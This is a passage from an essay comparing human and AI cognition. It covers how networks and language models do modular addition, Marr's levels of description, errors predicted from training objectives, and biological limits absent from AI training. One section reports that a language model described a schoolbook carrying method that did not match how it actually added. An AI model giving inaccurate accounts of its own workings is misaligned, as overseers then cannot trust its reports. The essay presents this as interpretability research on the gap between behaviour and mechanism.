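The other 30 models reached a median of 78 per cent of the human level. Their greater accuracy doesn't explain the shortfall, since a model with 85 per cent accuracy and a person with 72 per cent could still have a κ of about 0.62.

Of the tests so far, this one bears most directly on whether AI systems share human biases, because biases show up in errors. The four exceptions show that a system can outperform people at a task and still find the same things hard. But all four are language models that can process images, so their agreement with people may partly reflect copying.

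The exceptions are also uncertain. There were only 80 silhouettes, and GPT-5.4-Pro exceeded the human level by 0.004. With 45 models tested on so few images, a few may exceed that level by chance. Humanlike error also doesn't seem to increase reliably with capability, since Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both scored well below Opus 4.6.

However, "human level" is an average over people who differ a great deal. Error consistency between pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Most models' errors were less like the group's than a typical person's were, but 34 of the 45 models scored at least as high against the whole group as the least typical person did against the other nine (0.313).

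A model's result on silhouettes is also a poor predictor of how it will do on other tasks. Different models did best on the study's other tasks, which involved picking the odd one out and counting groups of coloured points. The correlations between the model rankings were only 0.15 to 0.62.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Artificial systems also differ from one another, even in arithmetic. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12 and usually learned to represent them as points on a circle.

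Some networks then used what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Together they make 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. To do this with coordinates, the network has to multiply, because

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*.

Other networks used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point lies inside the circle, in the direction midway between 12 and 1. The midpoints for all other pairs that add up to 1, such as 11 and 2 or 6 and 7, lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint falls on.

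This method requires no multiplication, only something like an absolute value, which ordinary units compute easily. But it fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums are 6 and 8. The networks compensated by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

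Which algorithm a network learned depended on details such as its width and how freely it could use attention, which makes multiplication easier. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once. The training data were the same throughout, so the task did not determine the method. Differences in architecture made one solution easier to reach than another, as expected from condition (R) of the argument.

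McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single abstract algorithm, which resembles a classical result about remainders. If a whole number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each remainder recurs at its own interval, but together they identify one number. The grid-cell modules described earlier encode position in the same way. McCracken and colleagues find that networks with a range of architectures and depths use an approximate version of this method.

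Their reply is convincing within its scope, but the two procedures still differ. The Pizza algorithm's confidence varies between input pairs, unlike the Clock algorithm's, so someone who wants to predict a network's mistakes needs to know which procedure it uses.

### How a language model adds, and how it explains itself

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, adds in a way that few schools teach. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how it adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works only on the last digits, using the memorised fact that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, the two pathways give 95.

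When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations but had to develop its own way of calculating. A model's account of how it works is therefore poor evidence that it works as people do.

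Lindsey and colleagues study a simplified replacement for the model, which can miss or distort what the model does, and their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But they also tested the last-digit pathway in the model itself. In a citation where the model had to work out a year by the same addition, they replaced the component for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9". The model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as their account of the component predicts.

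Other language models also don't add the way schools teach. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* finds that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, describes an addition module that computes several remainders of the sum in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes the remainders after dividing the sum by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4.

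### Fractured representations

Some differences between two networks may stay hidden as long as their outputs are the same. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. In a fractured representation, the network handles one thing with several separate and partly redundant pieces. In an entangled one, behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other. Kumar and colleagues question the belief that representations naturally improve as networks get bigger.

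Two networks could draw the same symmetrical face, one using a single component for both eyes and the other using a separate component for each. If someone changed an eye component to enlarge its output, the first network would draw two larger eyes and the second would draw only one. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II (2025)* describes how two representations can match in everything one observes and still respond differently to an intervention.

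It is not yet clear how common such representations are in large models. If they are common, the theorems about matching units will often not apply, because those theorems assume networks have no redundant parts.

### Can the comparison methods be trusted?

Some of the apparent differences may come from the methods of comparison, as a defender of convergence could argue. Blurring the images, for example, removed part of one difference. But flexible methods can also hide differences. Researchers often stretch and mix a network's activity with a fitted linear map before comparing it with human data, and a map with enough freedom can make unlike systems look alike.

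Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the model that best predicts a set of judgements is the one that generated them. They fitted each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used one model at a time to generate artificial judgements, as variable as the human ones, and fitted all 20 models to these from scratch. With 100,000 judgements, the model that had generated them predicted them best less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it did so less than 80 per cent of the time. Less flexible fitting made the right model easier to identify, but all the models then predicted human judgements less well.

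This result weakens claims of convergence more than claims of divergence. If a flexible map can make the wrong model look best, a high score is weak evidence that a network works as people do. The grid-cell networks, for example, predicted brain activity well but navigated mainly with other units. A low score is stronger evidence of a difference, because a flexible map makes it easier for a network to match. Rankings of models are less reliable, including the finding that the most accurate networks predict neurons worse than their predecessors, because the errors Avitan and Golan found were systematic and favoured certain models. However, they studied only behaviour and do not claim that the problem is as bad for neural recordings.

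Several findings about divergence don't rely on this kind of fitting. Linsley and colleagues used a simple correlation to compare the parts of images that people and networks use. Feather and colleagues asked people what they saw. Their results could still mislead for other reasons, such as the strangeness of the images, but not because a fitted map was too flexible.

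## At which level of description might humans and AI systems converge?

Two systems can give the same answers but work them out differently, as language models and schoolchildren do when they add. Anyone who claims that humans and AI systems converge therefore has to specify in what respect. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr used a supermarket cash register to illustrate three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information.

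The *computational* level concerns what the system computes and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the items shouldn't matter, paying for the items in two piles shouldn't change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr calls it a theorem that these rules define addition.

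The four rules don't quite single out addition. A shop that cubed each price, added the cubes and took the cube root of the result would obey all four, but it would charge £1.26 for two £1 items. Leaving only addition requires a further rule, such as that raising a price by a penny raises the bill by a penny. This oversight matters for premise 3 of the argument from shared task constraints, that few solutions exist, because constraints can seem to allow a single solution when nobody has thought of the others.

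The *algorithmic* level concerns how a system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. To add 48 and 27, a cash register and a child may both add the last digits to get 15, write 5, carry 1, and then add 1, 4 and 2 to get 7, for a total of 75. A shopper might instead add 40 and 20, then 8 and 7, and then add 60 and 15. The *implementational* level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as transistors or neurons.

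Two systems can match at one level and differ at the next. The shopper and the register compute the same totals by different algorithms. The child and the register use the same algorithm but are made of different materials. Physically different systems can perform the same function, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*. The levels do constrain one another a little. Marr notes that a brain has far more connections than cells, which suits it to parallel processing, whereas conventional computers often do better one step at a time.

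The "why" at the computational level is also easy to mistake for a motive. A cash register totals prices because the shopkeeper wants a correct bill, and the register itself has no motive.

### Sorting the claims of convergence

Most claims about convergence between brains and networks concern the upper two levels:

| Claim | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and people recognise the same objects | Computational | Good for ordinary photographs, poor for unusual images |
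| Networks and visual cortex both use edge filters | Algorithmic (representation) | Good for the spatial layout of the filters |
| Networks integrate paths with grid cells, as animals do | Algorithmic (procedure) | Weak, since standard networks navigate mainly with other units |
| Language models add as schoolchildren do | Algorithmic (procedure) | Negative for the models studied |

Neurons and chips differ at the implementational level, but they can still be similar at higher levels. Marr compares a formula for filtering images with a piece of retina and a silicon chip, and considers all three similar at the most general level of description.

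Researchers can also misjudge which level their evidence concerns. *Surprisal*, defined as −log P(word | preceding words), measures how unexpected a word is, and psycholinguists often calculate it with a language model. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) objects to treating such values as a computational-level account of how people process language. Researchers who choose the language model that best fits human data have chosen a particular algorithm, often without knowing how it turns input into output.

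### What has to match for a trait to transfer?

A shopper on a tight budget may round £4.20 up to £5 and overestimate the bill. This is a sensible way to avoid running out of money at the till, though it looks like a bias if the goal is to estimate the total accurately. An AI system with the same problem and the same consequences of error might do the same, whatever procedure it uses. Another shopper forgets to carry the 1 and gets 65 for 48 + 27. To share that error, a system needs a procedure that carries digits and a memory that loses them. A cash register may carry digits too, but it wouldn't make this error because it doesn't lose them.

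*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes studying language models at all three levels, with methods that cognitive scientists developed for people. At the computational level, researchers compare a model's answers with its training objective or with an ideal solution. At the algorithmic level, they infer the model's representations and procedures from its errors and similarity judgments. At the implementational level, they alter activity inside the network to see whether the model's behaviour changes, much as neuroscientists use light to control particular cells.

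Probability judgements illustrate the computational method. For any event A, the quantity

P(A) + P(not A) − 1

should be zero. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.4 is off by 0.1. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's judgements deviate from such identities systematically, much as people's do. But other measures show less resemblance. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people's ratings of how likely something was formed three clusters, one of them near the middle of the scale. The models' ratings formed only two, with few in the middle.

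Even a close match between humans and AI systems may not show at which level a bias arises. People are more likely to call an argument valid if they agree with its conclusion, and language models have the same bias. Both may be judging whether the conclusion is true rather than whether it follows from the premises, in which case the bias comes from the problem they are solving. Or both may be judging validity with a shortcut, in which case a system with a better procedure would not have the bias.

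A capacity limit can belong to the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues describe models that process both images and text and, like people, easily find an object with a unique feature. Both have more trouble finding a red circle among red squares and blue circles, especially when there are many of them. The models also pair colours with the wrong shapes, as people do when remembering several objects. The proposed explanation is that a system will mix up objects if it processes many at once and uses the same features to represent them all. This limit could transfer to any system that works this way, with or without neurons, whereas a memory limit caused by neurons' energy use would transfer less easily.

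Ku and colleagues acknowledge that the levels sometimes blur. For instance, asking which procedure is best for a system with limited time and computing power applies the idea of an ideal solution to the algorithmic level. The argument from shared task constraints relies on this kind of reasoning. A shared problem alone gives little reason to expect humans and AI systems to use the same procedure, but adding similar resource limits might.

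Fear can be described at all three levels. At the computational level, its task might be to detect danger early and avoid it, even if that means some false alarms. The algorithm might interrupt other activities and direct attention to the threat. In people, the implementation includes a racing heart and stress hormones. A cash register that locks its drawer when someone tries to force it matches only the computational description. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI systems for consciousness, divides the implementational level into a system's internal causal structure, its functions as an organism and its coupling to its environment. If fear depends on having a body to keep alive, an AI system could copy the human algorithm for handling threats and still not feel fear.

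### Predicting errors from the training task

The computational level can also help predict where AI systems will differ from people. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from the problem that engineers train a language model to solve, rather than the tasks that users later give it. They compare this to explaining an animal's abilities by its way of life. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored food. A language model's main training problem is to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected models to do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should make no difference.

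Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

One of McCoy and colleagues' tasks was to decode a *shift cipher*, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Only one output fits each message, so P(input | output) should be zero for all the others, and P(output) shouldn't matter. But a trained network only approximates these probabilities. Suppose it gives P(input | output) as 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.01 for a wrong one that is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text. Multiplying by relative frequency then gives the wrong sentence a higher score, 10 compared with 0.9. The researchers use this calculation to analyse the problem at the computational level, and don't claim that models perform it.

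In 2023, researchers tested whether GPT-4, then among the best models, could decode messages in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet. The most probable messages were sentences from a news site. The researchers made less probable ones by substituting unlikely words, and for the least probable they also shuffled the word order. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the most probable messages and 13 per cent of the least probable. It also did worse with shifts that are rare on the internet. For example, when given a message with a shift of 12, it decoded a remark about poor planning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

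People would probably find sensible sentences easier too, since they can guess a word from its neighbours. The effect of the shift is better evidence that AI systems differ from people, because someone who understands the method can move letters just as well by 12 places as by 13.

The follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested OpenAI's o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. It did much better than earlier models on many tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also had less trouble with rare tasks than earlier models had. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it generated far more text before answering when it had to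 use the second letters, which is the rarer task. McCoy and colleagues conclude that one has to consider every kind of optimisation that shaped a system, not only its pretraining.

Two studies from 2025 found traces of the same tendency. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, GPT-4o had to decode the nonsense string "udnler coptzh" by moving each letter back three places. The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o's written steps were correct, but its final answer was "ranker zlmqwe", which replaced the first nonsense word with an English one. *CipherBank* reports that models generally decoded familiar text, such as quotations from Shakespeare, better than less structured text.

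Giving a model tools can completely change how a task is done. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models that reasoned in words levelled off at 17 to 45 per cent accuracy on a set of artificial tasks, but reached 77 to 95 per cent when they could delegate the work to a tool. A decoding program works equally well on common and rare sentences. So a prediction based on a model's training may not apply to a larger system that contains the model.

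McCoy and colleagues' approach and the argument from shared task constraints share the assumption that the problem a system has to solve shapes its behaviour. But language models are trained to predict internet text, which natural selection never required of humans. Where the problems differ, the same assumption gives a reason to expect behaviour to differ, including on tasks that both people and models can do.

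### Does matching behaviour show a shared mechanism?

Researchers often infer a similar mechanism from similar behaviour. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) argue that this inference commits the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*. If a model does what humans do, we should expect it to correlate with human behaviour or brain activity. But such a correlation doesn't prove that the model does what humans do, just as a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained.

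Different mechanisms can carry out the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisability. This is why it is a mistake to infer that a system works as humans do because it correlates with human data. Guest and Martin imagine two clocks that look identical from outside, one clockwork and the other digital. Both tell the time, but studying the inside of the digital clock won't teach you how the clockwork one works. Correlation with human data also doesn't guarantee that a system does what humans do. Some networks agree with people about ordinary photographs but label a subtly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

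Centaur, a more recent example, is a language model that researchers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still fits people's choices when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it doesn't use the instructions' meaning. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that Centaur matches people only at the computational level.

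Defenders of the inference can reply that it is probabilistic. A match doesn't prove that two systems share a mechanism, but it can make this more likely:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | shared mechanism) / P(match | different mechanism).

If a shopper and a machine both always add correctly, their totals will match whatever procedures they use. Good performance therefore reveals little about procedure. An OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still describes the nature of AI reasoning as unsettled.

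Errors can be more informative than correct answers. Suppose a machine gets 65 for 48 + 27, as a shopper who forgot to carry would. If 90 per cent of its errors would be of this kind under the shopper's procedure, but only 5 per cent under a different one, this error multiplies the odds that the machine uses the shopper's procedure by 18. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1. More errors of the same kind would eventually stop helping, because another procedure that omits carrying would produce them too. Ruling out that procedure would require a different test, such as whether sums with more carrying take longer.

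Marr used this kind of evidence. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for how the brain combines the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use this algorithm, and later experiments supported their second one, which solved the same problem.

Guest and Martin accept that cautious wording can make the inference probabilistic, and that scientists may infer the best available explanation. But they suspect that the field may not yet have any good explanations. This is a serious problem because nobody can estimate P(match | different mechanism) well without knowing what the other mechanisms might be. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) suggests a way forward by treating networks as a language for expressing computational hypotheses. Researchers can then build rival networks and look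 for inputs on which the networks' predictions differ.

Linguists have had a similar dispute over whether language models reveal anything about how people process sentences. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, agree that the models don't replace linguistic theories, but think researchers can use them to form good hypotheses about the brain. They cite similarities between neural networks and the visual system, and between parts of the transformer and models of human working memory. Using a model to form a hypothesis avoids the fallacy, since someone still has to test it on people.

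*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) goes further, claiming in its subtitle that humans and language models share mechanisms for everyday reasoning. Across 42 models, a measure of how strongly a model preferred one answer to another predicted how many people would answer the same question correctly. Human accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in this measure. The relationship barely changed after controlling for how common the word sequences were and how predictable the text was to GPT-2, an older model. This makes it less likely that the match arises only because people and models both do better with familiar wording. But the models may have learned from human text which inferences people find easy, which could produce the same match without a shared mechanism.

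## Which human traits depend on biological limits that AI training lacks?

Much of human psychology may depend on limits that machines lack, such as the unreliable memory that makes people forget to carry the 1 when adding. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) proposes that limited time, computation and communication give human thinking its character. Other animals share these limits, but they mostly don't apply to AI systems.

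### Time, computation and communication

People have limited time, so they must learn from little data. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not survive to see them all, and even a whole lifetime is less than a million hours. People therefore need strong *inductive biases*, which are the factors other than data that influence what a learner concludes. Lifespan also affects how long exploring is worthwhile, because trying something new is more useful to someone with many chances left to use what they learn. This may be why children explore more than adults.

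Engineers can often collect more data. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths calculates that a person speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 5,000 years to say that much.

Limited computation makes people break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube take about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work through subgoals, such as finishing one side. Computers have found solutions of at most 20 moves from every starting position, but these have little structure for a person to learn. Griffiths describes the choice of how to think as a trade-off, in which the best computation *c* is the one with the highest

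expected utility of the action that *c* leads to − cost(*c*).

Suppose a quick look at a chess position leads to a move worth 10 on average, and a long search leads to one worth 12. If we subtract 1 for the effort the look takes a person and 5 for the search, the look is better, by 9 to 7. If we subtract only 0.1 and 0.5 for a machine, the search is better, by 11.5 to 9.9. The person and the machine should therefore use different methods to play the same game.

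Limited communication means that people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths explains language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals as ways around this limit. Engineers can copy a trained network exactly, or train one network on experience that many copies gather in parallel, so AI systems may not need these workarounds. The three limits also make one another worse. A short life would matter less if people could pass on everything they had learned before they died.

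### Energy, wiring, genes and bodies

Brains also have a limited energy budget. *Less is More* (2025) attributes the small capacity of human working memory and the low rate at which neurons fire to this limit. Artificial networks use energy too, but a standard network uses about the same amount whether its units are active or silent, because the chip does the same multiplications either way. Keeping units silent during training would therefore save little energy. Neurons are also unreliable, so a brain has to encode information in ways that survive noise. Engineers sometimes add noise during training, as with dropout, but they choose how much. Long connections take up space and energy in a brain, whereas the units of most artificial networks have no position in space, so their connections have no length.

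The genome limits how much of the brain's wiring humans can inherit, a constraint that *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) calls the *genomic bottleneck*. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides that can each store 2 bits, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ in total. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would take at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Humans can therefore inherit only rules for growing a brain, although a worm with 302 neurons can inherit its exact wiring.

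Such rules can still produce elaborate behaviour. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig their own species' style of burrow. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so evolution could presumably have given us a bigger one. Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful, because only fairly general rules fit through it. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* supports this idea with artificial networks. Compressing a network's weights into a much smaller description produced simple circuits that could be reused and adapted.

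AI developers usually don't impose a genomic bottleneck. When they start a new network from an old one, they copy most or all of the old network's weights. In 2019 Zador argued that only a machine with a brainlike structure could match human abilities, and noted that networks fell short of a four-year-old in language and reasoning. Language models have since far surpassed four-year-olds in both, so those abilities don't require a genomic bottleneck, although learning them from as little data as a child has might require one.

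An animal has to keep its body alive while it learns, but a language model has no body to keep alive and can make millions of mistakes in training. This difference matters for traits such as hunger and fear, which help animals survive.

AI systems also have constraints that brains lack. Engineers who use gradient descent favour designs that let them calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. A standard transformer applies a fixed number of layers to each token. It retains nothing from a conversation beyond its *context window*, the stretch of text it can process at once, unless developers store the information or retrain the model. These constraints can produce traits that people don't have. For example, because language models receive tokens rather than letters, some have miscounted the letters in words they used correctly.

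### Adding one limit at a time

Researchers can test whether a limit produces a trait by adding the limit to a network and keeping the task the same. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*. The limit they studied was the number of fibres in the optic nerve, which carries everything the eye sends to the brain. They trained convolutional networks to sort small greyscale photographs into ten categories. The first two layers represented the retina, and the later ones represented the visual areas of the brain. The researchers varied the number of channels (sets of units that apply the same filter across the image) at the retina's output.

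When the simulated retina's output had 32 channels, as many as the other layers, its units mostly had oriented receptive fields. With four or fewer channels, they had round fields with an opposing surround, like the cells of a real retina, and oriented fields appeared in the next layer, as in the cortex. A second narrow layer, added to represent the relay station between eye and cortex, also developed round fields. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) extends the design to colour and reports units that respond in opposite ways to different colours.

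The networks classified images better when their retinal output had more channels, so an engineer who wants accuracy has a reason to leave out the limit on channels. The kind of limit also matters. An earlier model by other researchers had produced round receptive fields using noisy images and a penalty on activity, but when Lindsey and colleagues added both to a network with a wide retinal output, its receptive fields stayed oriented.

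The effect of a narrow output also depended on how many layers followed the retina. With few layers after it, the retina began the work of recognising objects, whereas with many it passed the image on more faithfully. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this explains why the most common type of output cell in a mouse's retina seems to detect predators overhead, while the most common type in primates transmits the image almost unprocessed.

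Energy is the limit in Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*. *Predictive coding* is the theory that the brain suppresses the input it expects and mainly processes surprises. Ali and colleagues gave recurrent networks sequences of handwritten digits in numerical order, with 0 following 9. Each of the 784 units received the brightness of one pixel. A unit's total input at time *t* was

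*a*ₜ = *p*ₜ + *x*ₜ,

where *x*ₜ is the input from its pixel and *p*ₜ is the input from other units. The networks had no task except to minimise the average size of *a*ₜ, which stood for the energy cost of signalling. If a pixel is about to contribute 0.8, the other units can bring the total to zero by contributing −0.8, but only if the network's activity already encodes which digit comes next.

The networks learned to cancel the expected digit, and did so more precisely as a sequence went on. About 17 units in each network carried predictions, while several hundred others responded to surprises. When the researchers disabled the prediction units, energy use no longer fell during a sequence. Disabling the same number of other units made little difference.

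This is less surprising than it sounds, since minimising *a*ₜ amounts to training *p*ₜ to be the negative of *x*ₜ, which is a prediction. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the loss did not require separate groups of prediction and error units. The result also depended on the choice of energy penalty. When they penalised only the units' output, the networks learned broad suppression rather than sharp predictions. *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* (Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann, 2025) reports a similar experiment, in which a network learned to predict what each eye movement would bring into view. Language models learn to predict without any such energy penalty, because their loss directly rewards correct predictions. Their success at prediction is therefore no evidence that they have the brain's prediction and error units.

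*AI system self-organises to resemble brains of complex organisms* (Gates Cambridge, 2023) describes a third experiment, on wiring. Jascha Achterberg and colleagues placed the units of recurrent networks in a virtual space and penalised long connections. When trained on a simple maze task, the networks developed clusters of nearby units with similar functions, and enough links between clusters for signals to cross the network in a few steps. According to the University of Cambridge, they also developed highly connected hubs, and single units came to encode more than one thing, such as several places in the maze.

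Penalising long connections should produce short ones. The mixed coding is more interesting because the penalty doesn't directly reward it. Some modularity arises without a wiring penalty, however. *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks* reports that networks trained on many tasks form groups of units with specialised functions even without one. Adding the penalty brings the members of each group close together. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) varied the strength of a wiring penalty and the size of the network. All the networks did well at the task, but the most efficient brainlike wiring appeared only in a narrow range of penalties, so the task alone could not have produced it.

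### Why frequent words are short

*Compression and the origins of Zipf's law of abbreviation* (2015) notes that more frequent words tend to be shorter in every human language that researchers have tested. This saves effort. If one meaning comes up 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, giving them words of one and five letters makes the average length 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 letters. Swapping the words raises the average to 4.6.

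In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) tested whether two networks that had never encountered human language would use shorter messages for more common inputs. A speaker network received one of 1,000 inputs and produced a message of up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40. A listener network had to identify the input from the message. As with words, a few inputs were very common and most were rare. Training rewarded only correct identification, and the networks were free to develop any code.

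The AI systems developed a code that worked, but it used the longest messages for the most frequent inputs, whereas human languages tend to use shorter words for more frequent meanings. Weighted by frequency, the average message was 29.4 symbols long, compared with 3.68 letters for common English words and 2.29 symbols for the best possible code.

To find the cause, Chaabouni and colleagues examined untrained networks. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages and produced symbols much as random typing would. But untrained listeners responded more distinctly to long messages than to shorter codes, including human words. Long messages were therefore easier to tell apart, and they required no extra effort from the speaker. Chaabouni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also lost their preference for short words, and favored longer ones, when length in an artificial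 language required no extra effort.

Chaabouni and colleagues then added a cost for length to the loss:

new loss = old loss + α × message length.

With α at 0.5, the average message length fell to 7.22 symbols and frequent inputs got shorter messages. But fewer pairs of networks learned to communicate, and even fewer did when α was higher.

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, made two changes. Their "lazy" speaker pays for length only once communication works, because α depends on accuracy:

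α = accuracy⁴⁵ / 10.

The penalty per symbol is about 0.0009 at 90 per cent accuracy and 0.064 at 99 per cent. The "impatient" listener has to guess after every symbol, and the loss averages the errors of all its guesses, so information reduces the loss more when it comes early. Together, the length penalty and the impatient listener reduced the average message length from 29.91 symbols to 3.78, close to the average of 3.55 for four human languages.

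Neither change was enough alone. With only the impatient listener, frequent inputs got shorter messages, but the average was still around 20 symbols. With only the lazy speaker, messages stayed close to the maximum length. Ordinary speakers put nearly all the information at the end of a message, so shortening it reduced the listener's accuracy, which switched off the length penalty. With an impatient listener, speakers put the information at the beginning, so they could drop the rest without losing accuracy.

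Random typing can also produce a code in which frequent words are short, so this pattern in human languages doesn't prove that people are saving effort. But the experiments show that successful communication alone doesn't produce it.

### When should a trait transfer?

In the visual and communication experiments, the solution changed with the limit even though the task stayed the same. This suggests that shared tasks give a reason to expect a human trait in an AI system only if the constraints that produce the trait in people also act on the system. In the earlier calculation, a missing constraint sets *q* to zero, leaving only the base rate *b*.

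AI systems may still often have human traits whose human causes they lack, but those traits would need another explanation. Language models, for example, use short words for common things because they learned from people who do. One shared constraint also isn't always enough to produce a shared trait. Grid cells, for example, depend on a scarcity of neurons together with several other conditions.

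| Human trait | Limits thought to produce it | Are they part of current AI training? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from few examples | Short lives and dangerous mistakes | Mostly not, since developers can add data |
| Working through subgoals | Fixed computing power | Partly, where training penalises long reasoning |
| Teaching | No way to copy a brain's contents | No, since engineers can copy weights |
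| Short words for frequent meanings | Effort of speaking, impatience of listeners | Not in pretraining, though models copy the words |
| Round receptive fields in the retina | Narrow optic nerve | Not usually |
| Separate prediction and error cells | Energy cost of signalling | Not usually |
| Specialised areas in one place | Cost of long connections | Not usually |
| Innate skills from general wiring rules | Small genome | No, since new networks can inherit whole sets of weights |

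Some of these limits are returning in AI systems, however. Each token a model generates takes time and costs money, and context windows restrict how much text it can use. Griffiths expects AI systems to be more like people when they have to learn a new user's preferences quickly or make decisions while driving. Few machines face all three human limits at once, because few have to be independent, fast and good at many things. A space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth might be an exception. Achterberg expects robots in the physical world to develop more brainlike networks, because they have to process new sensory input while controlling a body.

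Some human traits do depend on biological limits that AI training lacks, but a comparable limit has to act during training to produce similar traits in an AI. Speaker networks developed short messages because training penalised long ones. Capping the length of a finished model's answers may just cut them off mid-sentence. Penalising long reasoning during reinforcement learning favours shortcuts and reusable partial solutions, much as limited computation does in people.

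The limit also has to be of a similar kind. A large context window can hold several books word for word, whereas human working memory holds only a few items. A model that runs out of context may benefit from keeping notes, as people do, but it doesn't need to split a phone number into chunks. AI agents that work in teams also face a communication limit, since they often exchange text rather than weights. But they already have human language, so humanlike communication would be poor evidence of convergence.

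Limited computation is the human constraint most likely to affect future AI systems, because developers and users pay for every calculation. Griffiths traces many human errors of judgement to this constraint, since people can do only so much computation and have to rely on rules of thumb. If any human biases arise independently in AI systems, these errors are good candidates.

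## Do human biases reappear in systems that never learned from people?

A system that has never learned from people can't have copied their biases. This lowers the base rate *b* in the earlier calculation, so finding a human trait in such a system is much better evidence that shared constraints produced it.

Borrowed design remains a possible explanation, however, because researchers often choose a system's architecture, tasks and rewards in order to explain people or animals.

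### Biases as a good use of limited computation

To predict which biases should reappear, one needs an explanation of why people have them. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that many biases result from making the best use of limited time and mental resources. Among the strategies that a brain can carry out, the best is the one with the highest

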